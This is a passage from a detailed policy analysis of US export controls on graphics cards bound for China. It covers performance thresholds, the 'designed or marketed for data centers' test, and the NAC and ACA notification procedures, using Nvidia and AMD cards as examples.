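Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia never fully locked the RTX 4090D, so users could raise its clock speed until it performed like an RTX 4090. By calculation, a 2 percent increase in clock speed takes the card past a TPP of 4,800, and a 12 percent increase brings it level with the RTX 4090. Overclocking does not change the card's legal status, because the technical notes use the highest performance that the manufacturer claims. A large data center would probably not overclock its cards, because a few percent more speed would not justify the additional crashes.

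The RTX 4090D has a density of 7.7. If Nvidia had sold the same card for servers, it would have fallen under paragraph .a, and an exporter would have needed a license to send it to China. The L20, a data-center card that Nvidia planned for China in late 2023, uses the same AD102 die. To stay out of 3A090 altogether, a server card with a die that size needs a density below 3.2, which limits its TPP to about 1,945. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, and the exemption let the gaming card have two and a half times as much.

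Nvidia's other two designs for Chinese data centers at the time were just as close to a limit. The small L2 had a TPP of 1,544, under the floor of 1,600. The H20, a slower relative of the H100, had a TPP of 2,368, under the 2,400 at which paragraph .b starts to cover low-density chips. Because the limits are precise, a manufacturer knows exactly how much performance it can sell. Nvidia used nearly all of it each time, and did so again in 2025 with the RTX 5090D.

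Gina Raimondo, then the Secretary of Commerce, had warned chipmakers against redesigning a chip around a limit in a way that still enabled AI work: "I'm going to control it the very next day." The RTX 4090D seems to fit that description, but BIS did not lower the consumer limit to cover it.

### The 70-teraflop confusion

For a few days in spring 2024, BIS appeared to have done this. BIS (2024) published corrections and clarifications to the October 2023 rule, effective April 4, that mentioned a limit of 70 "weighted teraflops". Several news sites noticed that the RTX 4090D was rated at 73.5 teraflops and reported that its sale to China was now illegal. Tom's Hardware even speculated about a successor with 69.7 teraflops.

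The two figures measured different things. Weighted teraflops are the unit of adjusted peak performance (APP), an older measure that in 2006 replaced the MTOPS of the Power Mac era. BIS applies APP to whole computers and counts only calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for high-precision simulations. An exporter multiplies each processor's 64-bit speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which handles many numbers at once, or by 0.3 if it is not, then adds the results for all processors that share memory. Four H100s at 67 teraflops each come to 241 weighted teraflops, far over the limit.

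The RTX 4090D's 73.5 teraflops are for 32-bit numbers. Games rarely need 64-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia puts very little hardware for it into gaming chips, and the card reaches only 1.15 64-bit teraflops, or about one weighted teraflop. Reaching 70 weighted teraflops would take 68 of these cards with shared memory, and they have no hardware for sharing it. Nvidia explained this to the press, and Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer both corrected their articles on April 4. The limit for the RTX 4090D was still a TPP of 4,800.

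The episode shows that the effect of a performance limit depends on which arithmetic it measures. Speed in 64-bit arithmetic would be the wrong measure for BIS to use, even though it would separate gaming cards from the H100 very cleanly, because the H100 outperforms an RTX 4090D almost sixtyfold. AI models do not need 64-bit numbers, so a manufacturer could remove the 64-bit hardware from an accelerator and lose almost nothing that an AI company cares about.

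### What a fixed threshold does over time

The 4,800 limit has stood still since 2023, but gaming cards have not. Nvidia's four latest generations up to 2025 compare as follows, with TPP rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Gaming generation | Top gaming card | TPP | Next tier | TPP | Comparable accelerator | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | RTX 2080 Ti | 1,800 | RTX 2080 | 1,400 | V100 | 2,000 |
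| 2020 | RTX 3090 | 2,300 | RTX 3080 | 1,900 | A100 | 5,000 |
| 2022 | RTX 4090 | 5,300 | RTX 4080 | 3,100 | H100 | 15,800 |
| 2025 | RTX 5090 | 6,700 | RTX 5080 | 3,600 | B200 | 36,000 |

In 2020 no gaming card came near a TPP of 4,800. Since 2022 the top model has exceeded it, and the tier below is getting closer. TPP rose by about 15 percent from the RTX 4080 to the RTX 5080. Two more increases of that size would bring the tier to almost exactly 4,800, while one increase like that from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 4080 would take it well past. The limit, which originally affected a single enthusiast card, would then cover a product that sells in much larger numbers. Nvidia could reduce that card's performance for China too, but Chinese gamers would then get no faster cards from one generation to the next.

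The last columns show that the gap between accelerators and gaming cards of the same generation has grown. The V100 was barely faster than the best gaming card of 2018, whereas the B200, which combines two large dies in one package, has more than five times the TPP of the RTX 5090. BIS could now set a TPP limit of 10,000 that would separate every gaming card in the table from the H100 and B200 without an exemption.

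A performance limit high enough to exempt the RTX 4090 would also exempt the A100, which scores lower on both speed and density. Whether that is acceptable depends on what BIS wants to prevent. If a given amount of computing is dangerous regardless of what the rest of the world has, the A100 is as much of a concern as it was in 2022, and so is a gaming card of the same speed. If BIS wants to keep China some distance behind the leading American companies, it could raise the limit as those companies' chips improve.

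BIS (2026) made accelerators eligible for case-by-case review of sales to China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below a separate limit. AMD's MI325X, one of two chips BIS named as examples, has a TPP of about 20,900. The consumer limit stayed at 4,800, less than a quarter of the TPP limit for accelerators.

TPP describes a finished product, so a foundry that receives a design file cannot screen it for TPP or density. According to CSET, the foundry has to rely on what the customer tells it. BIS (2025) responded in January 2025 by adding a note to 3A090.a, which requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are .a chips for data centers unless there is accepted evidence to the contrary. In November 2026 BIS further limited how some designers can supply that evidence, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.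 Nvidia, an established American designer, can vouch for its own gaming chips, but a Chinese start-up's new graphics chip counts as a data-center accelerator until someone shows that it is not.

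## Drawing the line by purpose: "designed or marketed" for data centers

The consumer exemption depends on a chip's purpose, which no formula can determine. BIS's test is whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for data centers, and exporters have to apply it to both gaming cards and the professional cards that architects and film studios use.

### The wording and its effects

The note to 3A090 exempts chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" if their TPP is below 4,800. Faster chips stay in the entry, and section 740.8 of the regulations determines which of them can use a license exception. In the version last updated in November 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* opens both exceptions to chips in 3A090, except for "items designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" that also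 meet the conditions of paragraph .a. The two provisions lead to these outcomes:

| | TPP below 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Not designed or marketed for data centers** | Outside 3A090, so no license or notification under that entry (RTX 4090D) | In paragraph .a, but eligible for an exception: notification for China, none for certain other destinations (RTX 4090) |
| **Designed or marketed for data centers** | Depends on density: license (L4), exception (any chip in paragraph .b) or outside 3A090 (L20) | In paragraph .a and not eligible for either exception, so a license is necessary (H100) |

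Purpose makes the biggest difference in the left-hand column, which covers dense chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800. These chips need a license if they are designed or marketed for data centers and are not controlled at all otherwise, which is why the L4 needs a license and the RTX 4070 Ti does not. Above 4,800, data-center chips need a license and other chips need only a notification.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same phrase again in April 2024, when it revised how it reviews license applications under its rules on supercomputers and chipmaking. Applications for China under those rules normally face a presumption of denial, but BIS made a case-by-case exception for advanced chips other than data-center chips in paragraph .a. It said these chips are less sensitive and, in one passage, that they are not "advanced-node" chips. The second claim is wrong for the RTX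 4090, which meets the regulations' definition of an advanced-node chip because TSMC makes it with non-planar transistors. The fastest gaming cards get milder treatment because of their purpose, even though their silicon is as modern as an H100's.

### Reading the test word by word

BIS evidently applies the word "designed" to the finished product rather than the die. Nvidia puts the same AD102 die into the RTX 4090 and the L40S server card, so a test based on the die's purpose would have to treat both alike. But BIS created the notification procedure for fast "consumer-grade" chips when the RTX 4090 was the only gaming card above the limit. Design in this sense includes how many compute blocks a company switches on after manufacturing the die, how much memory it adds and which cooler it fits.

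When BIS described the documents it wants from exporters, it referred to the "intended design goal", which points to the maker's aim rather than the card's capabilities. On that reading, a card that runs well in a server but wasn't designed for data centers can still be exempt. A card designed for two purposes is harder to classify, but the wording doesn't require data centers to be the only purpose, or even the main one.

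Many other entries on the control list use the term "specially designed", which the regulations define at length. The definition excludes some items, such as certain parts that a company developed for general use. BIS used only the word "designed" in the consumer exemption, so exporters can't rely on that definition or its exclusions.

A chip loses the exemption if it is either designed or marketed for data centers. A gaming card fails the test if its maker starts advertising it for server racks, even if the hardware stays the same. A server accelerator packaged as a gaming product fails because of its design. Someone who read only the note's phrase "not designed or marketed" might think a chip qualifies if it was designed for data centers but not marketed for them, or the reverse. The meaning is clear in Section 740.8, which uses the phrase without "not".

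BIS did not specify whose marketing determines whether a chip is "marketed" for data centers. Nvidia supplies GeForce chips to companies such as Asus and Gigabyte, which build cards and advertise them under their own names. Server builders and resellers also advertise the cards. If anyone's advertising counted, one reseller's web page about RTX 4090 servers could disqualify the card from the exemption for every exporter. But if BIS considered only Nvidia's advertising, card makers could openly market their cards for data centers without affecting the exemption.

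The filing requirement suggests an answer between these extremes. The exporter has to document how the item is marketed, most naturally with the manufacturer's data sheet. An exporter whose own brochure offered the same card for server racks would have trouble convincing BIS that the card was not marketed for data centers.

The exemption depends on where a card is designed or marketed to be used, not on the type of work it does. In 2025 AMD introduced the Radeon AI PRO R9700, a workstation card with 32 gigabytes of memory, promoted for running AI models on desktop computers. It has a TPP of about 3,060 and a density of about 8.6, which would put a data-center card in paragraph .a. As long as AMD designs and markets it only for desktops, the card is exempt, despite the "AI" in its name. A card for streaming video games from a provider's servers to players at home is not exempt, because it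 is a data-center product even if it runs only games.

Neither the note nor section 740.8 defines "datacenter." A warehouse full of servers clearly is one, but it is less clear whether the word covers a university's server room, a rack of workstations at an animation studio or a hall full of machines that mine cryptocurrency. A card maker that advertises to all three can't be sure whether it is marketing its cards for data centers.

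BIS could have set a minimum size for a data center. It did something similar in November 2026 for remote access, where the new license requirement applies only above a certain amount of computing power. That rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites with network connections that let them share resources and work as one. An operator with several sites can use this description to work out its total, but a card maker can't use it to decide whether a customer's server room counts as a data center.

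Section 740.8 covers both 3A090 chips and computers that contain them, and for a computer, the purpose of the whole machine seems to matter. Eight RTX 4090s in retail boxes can qualify for notification. If an exporter installs the same cards in a rack server, the server is designed for data centers and contains paragraph .a chips, so the exporter would probably need a license. The buyer could avoid this by ordering the cards and the empty server separately.

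### The evidence BIS asks for

Under section 740.8, a notification has to include the chip's TPP, its performance density, and a data sheet or other documentation showing how the chip is designed and marketed, in particular "whether it is designed or marketed for datacenter ...". BIS spelled out these requirements in April 2024.

The seller or the manufacturer writes most of this evidence. BIS does not require sales records, customer lists or planning documents from a chip's development, although an exporter could include them as "other documentation". A data sheet is good evidence of how a company presents a product, but weaker evidence of what the company designed it for.

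Exporters must supply these documents only when they use the notification procedure. Under American export rules, companies normally classify their own products, though they can ask BIS for a ruling. An exporter who decides that a card with a TPP of 4,700 is not a data-center product can therefore ship it to China without filing anything, while an exporter with a card at 5,300 has to submit the documents and wait. BIS checks the maker's purpose least closely for the cards that the test frees from control entirely. The same is true of shipments under ACA, which involve no notification.

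### Names, prices and coolers

Anyone who has shopped for graphics cards can usually tell a gaming card from a server card. These are the usual signs:

| Sign | Gaming cards | Data-center cards | Problem as a legal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | GeForce, Radeon RX | H100, L40S, AMD Instinct | The maker can change it at no cost |
| Price | $1,999 for an RTX 5090 at launch | Tens of thousands of dollars for a top accelerator | Prices move with supply and demand |
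| Sales channel | Shops and PC makers | Server makers and cloud companies | Resellers can buy gaming cards in bulk |
| Cooling and shape | Own fans, often three or more slots thick | Usually no fan, slim enough to pack closely | A workshop can replace the cooler |
| Drivers | Frequent updates for new games | Versions with long support for servers | The maker can change them after the sale |
| Warranty and support | Terms for individual buyers | Contracts for companies | A determined buyer can do without |

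BIS wrote none of these signs into the exemption. Some can still affect the result because they appear on the data sheet, which normally lists the product's name, cooling, dimensions and intended use. Price, sales channel and warranty usually appear elsewhere, so BIS would see them only if the exporter included them or the agency looked for them. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to make the sales channel decisive through a mass-market exclusion, but BIS has not done so.

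Unlike the other signs of a chip's purpose, price is expensive to fake. According to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs and offer about three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. A company that priced an accelerator like a gaming card would therefore lose most of its revenue from it. But a price ceiling would be a strange export control, because it would let fast chips into China as long as they were cheap.

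Coolers are easy to replace. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops that rebuild gaming cards with more memory or in a shape that suits servers. The rebuilt card is plainly designed for data centers, but the workshop makes it only after the original card has been lawfully exported.

#### Nvidia's driver license

Nvidia's license terms come closer to the wording of the exemption than any of the physical signs. In late 2017, Nvidia changed the license for its GeForce drivers, the software a computer uses to operate the graphics cards. The new license forbade using the drivers in data centers, except for blockchain processing, the work behind cryptocurrencies. Nvidia said it had not designed the cards to run around the clock in racks of servers. It also said it did not want to stop researchers who worked below data-center scale, but it gave no figure for that scale.

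The clause forbidding data-center use helps Nvidia show that it does not market GeForce cards for data centers, because a company can hardly advertise a use it forbids. The clause is less helpful in showing that the cards are not designed for data centers, because Nvidia would have had no reason to forbid the use if the cards had not worked there. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to forbid it, since companies that can't use gaming cards in data centers have to buy more expensive ones.

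The license is also a private contract. A Chinese company that runs GeForce drivers in a data center breaches its agreement with Nvidia, and it is up to Nvidia to enforce it. BIS did not make the data-center clause a condition of the exemption, so a gaming card from a maker without such a license could qualify too.

According to IAPS, the license also limits support and warranty coverage for data-center users of these cards. IAPS suggests that GPU makers go further by voiding the warranty on cards they suspect are in data centers in countries of concern, and by publicly committing to refuse customer support and software updates for those cards. These measures would make gaming cards less attractive to a company that needs thousands of them to work reliably, but would do little to deter a buyer who is prepared to repair the cards and keep using old drivers.

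### Professional cards

Engineers, designers and film studios buy professional graphics cards for workstations, which are powerful desktop computers. These cards have more memory than gaming cards and can correct memory errors. Many have a slim cooler that blows hot air out of the case, so several cards fit side by side. Nvidia's GeForce license bans data-center use, but the ban does not cover professional cards. Nvidia lets companies install professional cards such as the RTX 6000 Ada in a server and share each one among several remote users.

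A professional card therefore has some of the features of a data-center product even when its maker sells it for desks. The possible outcomes for Nvidia's cards, with TPP calculated from the company's published speeds, are as follows:

| Card | Main market | TPP | For China, if it is not a data-center product | For China, if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5880 Ada | Workstations | 4,430 | Exempt | License |
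| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstations | 5,830 | Notification | License |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | Workstations | About 8,000 | Notification | License |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Servers | Over 7,000 | Does not apply | License |

Nvidia introduced the RTX 5880 Ada in January 2024, less than three months after BIS published the new thresholds. It is a reduced RTX 6000 Ada, with 110 active compute blocks instead of 142 and the same 48 gigabytes of memory. Its density of about 7.3 would place it in paragraph .a if it were a data-center product, but it is exempt as a workstation card. The exporter can make that classification alone because the card's TPP is below 4,800. The card has twice the memory of the RTX 4090D and only about 6 percent less TPP, so it is more useful for many AI models.

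The Workstation and Server Editions of the RTX PRO 6000 differ mainly in cooling. The Workstation Edition has its own fans, while the Server Edition relies on the server's. Both have 188 active compute blocks and 96 gigabytes of memory. A Chinese buyer would get almost the same performance from either, but the exporter would need a license for the Server Edition and might be able to send the Workstation Edition after a notification.

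This difference shrank in January 2026, when BIS began reviewing license applications for data-center chips of this class case by case. Some difference remains because the January policy's testing requirement and shipment limit do not apply to a workstation card exported by notification.

Nvidia also sells a workstation version that uses half the power, the Max-Q Workstation Edition, and promotes it for computers with up to four cards. Each card has a TPP of about 7,000, so four have a combined TPP of about 28,000, nearly twice that of an H100, even though this version isn't marketed for data centers.

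#### The RTX PRO 6000D

The hardest case is the RTX PRO 6000D, a card that Nvidia developed only for China. When Nvidia announced the card in July 2025, it called the product fully compliant with American rules and suggested using it for AI in factories and logistics. Press reports described it as a product for inference, which means running finished AI models, and put its price at around 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. The expected customers included large internet companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told such companies to stop testing and ordering the card.

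How the RTX PRO 6000D was classified is not public. "Fully compliant" fits several answers. If the card uses a GB202 die of 750 square millimeters and counts as a data-center product, the thresholds give these results:

- With a TPP below 2,400, the card is outside 3A090.
- From 2,400 up to 4,440, it falls under paragraph .b, and the exporter can use the notification procedure.
- From 4,440 upward, it falls under paragraph .a, and the exporter needs a license.

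If Nvidia could treat it as a workstation card instead, it would be exempt up to 4,800. The RTX PRO name is poor evidence either way, because Nvidia uses it for both workstation cards and the Server Edition. Sales to internet companies that run AI services from data centers would count against treating it as a workstation card.

If the card did need a license, the January 2026 policy would probably not help Nvidia get one. The policy limits a product's shipments to China based on its American sales. Read literally, that limit is zero for a card that Nvidia does not sell in the United States.

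### Can the seller choose the category?

The main objection to a purpose test is that a company has a good deal of control over how the exemption applies to its products, because it chooses their names, brochures and coolers. By contrast, it can lower a chip's TPP only by giving up performance. The objection becomes more serious if the company's interests change.

So far, chipmakers' commercial interests have mostly supported the distinction. A chipmaker earns more from a data-center customer who buys an accelerator than from one who uses gaming cards instead. IAPS points out that this gives chipmakers a reason to keep gaming cards unattractive for large AI projects, and that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some of them. It also warns that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only products a company could sell to Chinese AI firms. The company would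 then want to make its gaming cards as useful in data centers as possible while still marketing them for gaming.

A company could take this only so far. Giving BIS false information about a product in a notification would be a violation. A company that can't advertise to data centers or promise them support will also find it harder to sell to them, although buyers who can't get accelerators may buy anyway. Above a TPP of 4,800, BIS can respond to a notification by requiring a license. IAPS wants it to do this for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads, whatever its maker intended, which would in effect mean judging the fastest cards by what they can do.

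#### Why IAPS would keep the test for now

IAPS nevertheless recommends that BIS keep the distinction between data-center chips and other chips for now, because it is very hard to write a precise technical definition that chip designers can't work around. IAPS knew of no proposed definition that was good enough. It wants BIS to eventually replace the purpose test with a technical classification, and it asks chipmakers to make the two kinds of chip more distinct so that this becomes possible.

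Nvidia's products for China support the first part of this argument. Nvidia only had to switch off a few compute blocks to get the RTX 4090D under the consumer limit. The same change would not have qualified the L20 for that limit, because the L20 is a data-center product.

But the RTX 5880 Ada and the RTX PRO line show that a company can also design around a purpose test, by making a workstation card with the memory and cooler a server needs and not mentioning servers on the data sheet. IAPS's argument shows that a purpose test is useful alongside technical limits, but not that it is hard to evade. The exemption would be much weaker without the ceiling of 4,800.

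#### Measures that a factory can check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has favored facts that someone other than the seller can verify. In January 2025 it wrote that companies trying to divert advanced chips may misstate their performance, and that a customer's contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing the design file. BIS therefore thought controls would work better with measures such as the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry can establish with the packaging company.

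If a foundry can't be sure how fast a chip is, it is even less likely to know which customers the designer has in mind. The two measures that BIS preferred don't solve this problem, because they can identify advanced silicon but can't separate a gaming card from a server card. The RTX 4090 and the L40S, for example, would get the same result on both measures because they share a die.

BIS dealt with this by deciding which companies to trust. In January 2025, it began to presume that advanced logic chips were for data centers. One way to overcome that presumption was for an approved packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Even the die in the mid-range RTX 5070 has about 31 billion, so this route was of little use for modern gaming cards. Another way was for the designer to be on a list of approved companies, which started with 33 names, including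 Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Sony.

For a large gaming chip, the result therefore depends on the designer's reputation as well as the product. The list also excludes companies headquartered in China, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. A purpose test may work tolerably well among a few large companies that have a lot to lose from lying to BIS, but it would be much less reliable if BIS had to trust every new chip designer.

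#### Industry's complaints about vagueness

Chip companies had complained about unclear rules before the consumer exemption existed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on the October 2022 controls, one commenter warned that companies which did not fully understand them would "over-comply" and hold back legitimate exports. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it simplified entry 3A090. The simpler entry did not define the words "designed or marketed".

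In its January 2024 comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote that the growing complexity of the rules made it hard for companies to comply, and that reasonable people could interpret the license requirements differently. For example, it asked whether BIS meant "headquartered" as a simple, objective test, such as where a company is incorporated, or a subjective one with several parts. Exporters face much the same choice with "designed or marketed". They could look only at the data sheet, which is simple but lets the seller control the result, or they could weigh the cooling, the customers and the sales channel, which is harder to manipulate but less predictable.

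The association also asked for a formal review process for notifications, with a right of appeal for companies that BIS tells to apply for a license. An appeal would matter most for professional cards, where BIS and the exporter can read the same data sheet differently.

But the industry does not always want more precise rules. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS has since rescinded, covered mainstream products "regardless of use case" and applied to consumer as well as data-center products. Ignoring a chip's use makes a rule easier to apply, but it removes the reason for treating gaming cards differently.

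BIS could keep the purpose test and make it more predictable by publishing its decisions. The association asked BIS for a public register of licenses by product category and key features, because companies otherwise rely on rumors and market research to learn what BIS will allow. If BIS also published its decisions on purpose this way, AMD could check how the agency had treated a comparable Nvidia workstation card before designing its own. However, a company that wanted to sell server cards as workstation cards could use the same register to learn which features to leave out.

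## The notification procedure for powerful consumer cards

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, are too fast for the consumer exemption, but exporters can ship them without a license under NAC or ACA. NAC lets an exporter send such a card to China after a wait of less than a month. However, Nvidia stopped selling the RTX 4090 there around the time the procedure took effect, and there is no public record of a gaming card going through it.

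### A filing, step by step

Suppose an exporter wants to send 200 RTX 5090s to a film studio in Shanghai. BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, in its November 2024 text, requires the exporter to have a written purchase order from the studio before shipping anything. If the exporter expects the studio to buy 500 cards over the year, it can notify BIS of all 500 in one notification and ship them in batches, as long as it has a purchase order for each batch and stays within the quantity and value it gave BIS.

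The exporter files the notification in SNAP-R, the online system BIS also uses for license applications. BIS asks for the card's model, TPP, performance density and data sheet, the quantity and value, everyone involved in the sale, and what the buyer will do with the cards. In answers from December 2023, BIS said that an exporter who doesn't know a chip's performance density can authorize the agency to ask the manufacturer. One notification can cover up to six products, though BIS recommends one model per filing.

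Each notification can name only one ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods abroad) and one end user. If a filing names more, BIS returns it without acting on it. BIS also does not accept a distributor as a party to the notification.

BIS then has 25 calendar days to respond, counted from the day the system registers the filing. The exporter can't treat the lack of a reply as approval. If BIS has not contacted the exporter by the 25th day, its tracking system issues either a confirmation number or a notice that the exporter must apply for a license. The count pauses during a catastrophe, a system failure of several days or a lapse in government funding. The federal shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, so an exporter who filed just before it could have waited 68 days.

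Once the exporter has the confirmation number, it enters the number in its electronic export declaration and ships the cards. The number is valid only for the exporter that filed. If a second company wants to sell the same card to the same studio, it has to file its own notification and wait another 25 days.

#### What BIS can refuse

In response to an exporter's question, BIS said that the 25 days are not just for checking specifications and that an eligible product may not pass. It reviews each notification for national security concerns and can require a license application because of the type of item, the quantity, the end user or the end use. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips for the same reason. BIS might, for example, clear an order of 200 cards for a film studio but not an order of 20,000 of the same card for a cloud company.

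This makes NAC more like a fast license review than a registration. Its one advantage over an ordinary application is that BIS must answer within a fixed time. But an exporter can't look up how BIS treated the last order of RTX 5090s, and a confirmation for one customer doesn't guarantee one for the next.

Section 740.8 excludes from NAC nearly all transactions that need a license under part 744 of the regulations, which covers dangerous users and uses, or part 746, which covers embargoes. A US government bulletin for exporters, *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024), gives Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria as examples of countries that lose eligibility. Exporters therefore cannot use NAC for several arms-embargoed countries, and China is by far the largest market left.

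### Why the procedure suits shops badly

Few gamers buy a card from the company that exports it. Board makers such as Asus and Colorful sell their cards to distributors, which supply the shops that sell to the public. When a shipment leaves for China, nobody in this chain knows who will end up with a particular card.

NAC requires the exporter to name the end user in advance. This seems to keep gaming cards out of shops, although BIS has not said that it intended to. BIS would return a filing that named the distributor instead. Naming each gamer would take 10,000 notifications to sell 10,000 people a card each, more than three times the number BIS expected in a year for all eligible chips.

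Cards can be resold inside China without notification, but importing them first requires a notification that names a real end user. An exporter who names a Chinese wholesaler as the end user, knowing it will resell the cards, gives BIS false information.

The procedure suits the film studio much better, and it would also suit a university or a chain of internet cafés. It would suit an AI company that wants 5,000 cards for a data center too, because the company is a single buyer that knows what it wants and can sign a purchase order. BIS can refuse that order because of its size or purpose. Still, the paperwork is easiest for the kind of customer that worries BIS most and nearly impossible for the ordinary gamer the consumer rules are meant to spare.

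### How the RTX 4090 left China

BIS announced the new rules on October 17, 2023. On the same day, Nvidia told investors in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission that six of its data-center products and the RTX 4090 would need licenses for China and the other listed countries. The requirement was due to start in mid-November.

News sites disagreed about what this meant for the gaming card. Some reported that the United States had banned it in China, while others pointed out that BIS had announced an exemption for consumer chips. That exemption ended at a TPP of 4,800, but the notification procedure also covered consumer chips above that level. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade-law summary, could easily give the impression that every gaming card was exempt, because it described "an exemption that will permit the export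 of chips for consumer applications" and linked the notification procedure to chips just below the restricted threshold.

On October 23 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement would apply immediately to products with a TPP of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. Nvidia disclosed this in a second filing the next day and named five affected accelerators. The RTX 4090 was not among them, so the earlier start date did not apply to it. From November 17, however, exporters needed either a license or a successful notification to send one to China. Some outlets had mistakenly reported that the card was exempt.

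Around that date the card disappeared from Nvidia's Chinese website and from the listings of large Chinese retailers. The remaining stock sold for far more than the official price of 12,999 yuan. At the end of December Nvidia announced the slower RTX 4090D at the same official price, and the RTX 4090 did not return to regular sale.

Nvidia has not publicly explained why it gave up the card instead of using NAC, but its comments on data-center products suggest a possible reason. In November 2023 it told investors that it was developing products for each regulatory category, including some for which the government did not want advance notice of every shipment. It took the same approach with gaming cards, and did so again in 2025 when it launched the RTX 5090D for China and the RTX 5090 for other markets. A company that sells through shops has good reason to prefer a card that is about 10 percent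 slower but needs no paperwork.

#### Has BIS ever cleared a gaming card?

No NAC approval for a gaming card is public, but BIS could have granted one without disclosing it, because it does not publish notifications and American law generally keeps export applications confidential. An exporter may well have used a confirmation number to send a few dozen RTX 4090s to a Chinese university without anyone outside the transaction knowing. Regular retail sales would be much harder to miss, and there is no sign of them.

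The nearest public case concerns an accelerator. Bloomberg reported in March 2024 that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear a chip it had weakened for the Chinese market, and that officials had told the company to apply for a license. It is unclear whether AMD had filed under NAC, but a company whose notification fails would also have to apply for a license.

#### The effect on board makers

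Many of the companies that build Nvidia's cards have factories in China, and some have their headquarters there or in Hong Kong. They lost their Chinese customers for the RTX 4090 and also faced restrictions on manufacturing it, because the rules cover the bare chip. Sending one to a factory in Shenzhen required a license or a notification even if the finished card would be sold in Germany. Moving production abroad did not fully solve the problem for a company based in China or Hong Kong, because the rules also applied based on where a company had its headquarters. Nvidia had warned in its first October filing that it might have to move some of its own operations out of the affected countries.

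PC Partner, which owns the Zotac and Inno3D brands, moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to Singapore in 2024 and set up production on the Indonesian island of Batam. At the time, a company based in Singapore could buy chips for the fastest gaming cards without a license, as long as its factory was outside the countries on the list. BIS added Singapore and Indonesia to that list in November 2026.

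### One exception becomes two

Under the original October 2023 rule, whether NAC required a notification depended on the destination. BIS later made the part without notification a separate exception, ACA. The change took effect on April 4, 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). Both exceptions remained in section 740.8 and applied to the same chips.

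Whether an exporter uses ACA or NAC depends on the destination and where the buyer is headquartered. ACA covers countries in groups D:1 and D:4 that are not under an arms embargo, such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. An exporter can send an RTX 5090 to a locally owned shop in Dubai without telling BIS in advance. If the shop belongs to a company headquartered in China, the exporter has to notify BIS under NAC and wait before shipping. ACA also covers transfers within China, so resale there needs no notification.

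An exporter using ACA must cite it in the export declaration. Section 740.8 also requires a written purchase order, even for a transfer within one country, which the regulations define as any change in an item's end user or end use there. Read literally, the rule requires a shop in Hanoi to get a written order before selling an RTX 5090 over the counter. An online order would probably be enough, but BIS has not written the requirement with shops in mind.

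### Sending an RTX 5090 abroad since November 2026

License exceptions NAC and ACA probably survived the rule of November 19, 2026, which repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster report that several license exceptions disappeared along with the Diffusion Rule. The investment writer Michael Gayed lists the deleted provisions in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). His list includes two exceptions that the Diffusion Rule had created, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance, but not NAC or ACA. Those two are older than the Diffusion Rule, which had only revised them, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The repeal should therefore have undone the revisions without removing the exceptions themselves.

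ACA's current country coverage is less certain. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. None of the five is in group D:1 or D:4, so ACA as written in 2024 does not cover them. BIS had no reason to include them then, because sending a card to a local buyer in those countries needed no license. Unless BIS has widened ACA, exporting an RTX 5090 to Singapore now requires a license.

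The results for different buyers are as follows:

| Buyer of an RTX 5090 | If ACA covers the same countries as in 2024 | If BIS has extended ACA to the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Film studio in Shanghai | Notification under NAC | Notification under NAC |
| Locally owned shop in Dubai | ACA, no notification | ACA, no notification |
| Locally owned shop in Singapore or Brazil | License | ACA, no notification |
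| American company's office in Singapore or Brazil | No license, but the exporter reports the sale | No license |
| Chinese company's office in Singapore or Brazil | Notification under NAC | Notification under NAC |

The middle column has some odd results. An exporter could send the card to a Chinese-owned company in Singapore after a notification, because NAC covers companies headquartered in China wherever they are, but would need a license to send it to a Singaporean-owned shop there. The exporter could send it to a shop in Dubai more easily than to either. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted this, which is a reason to think it has adjusted ACA or will.

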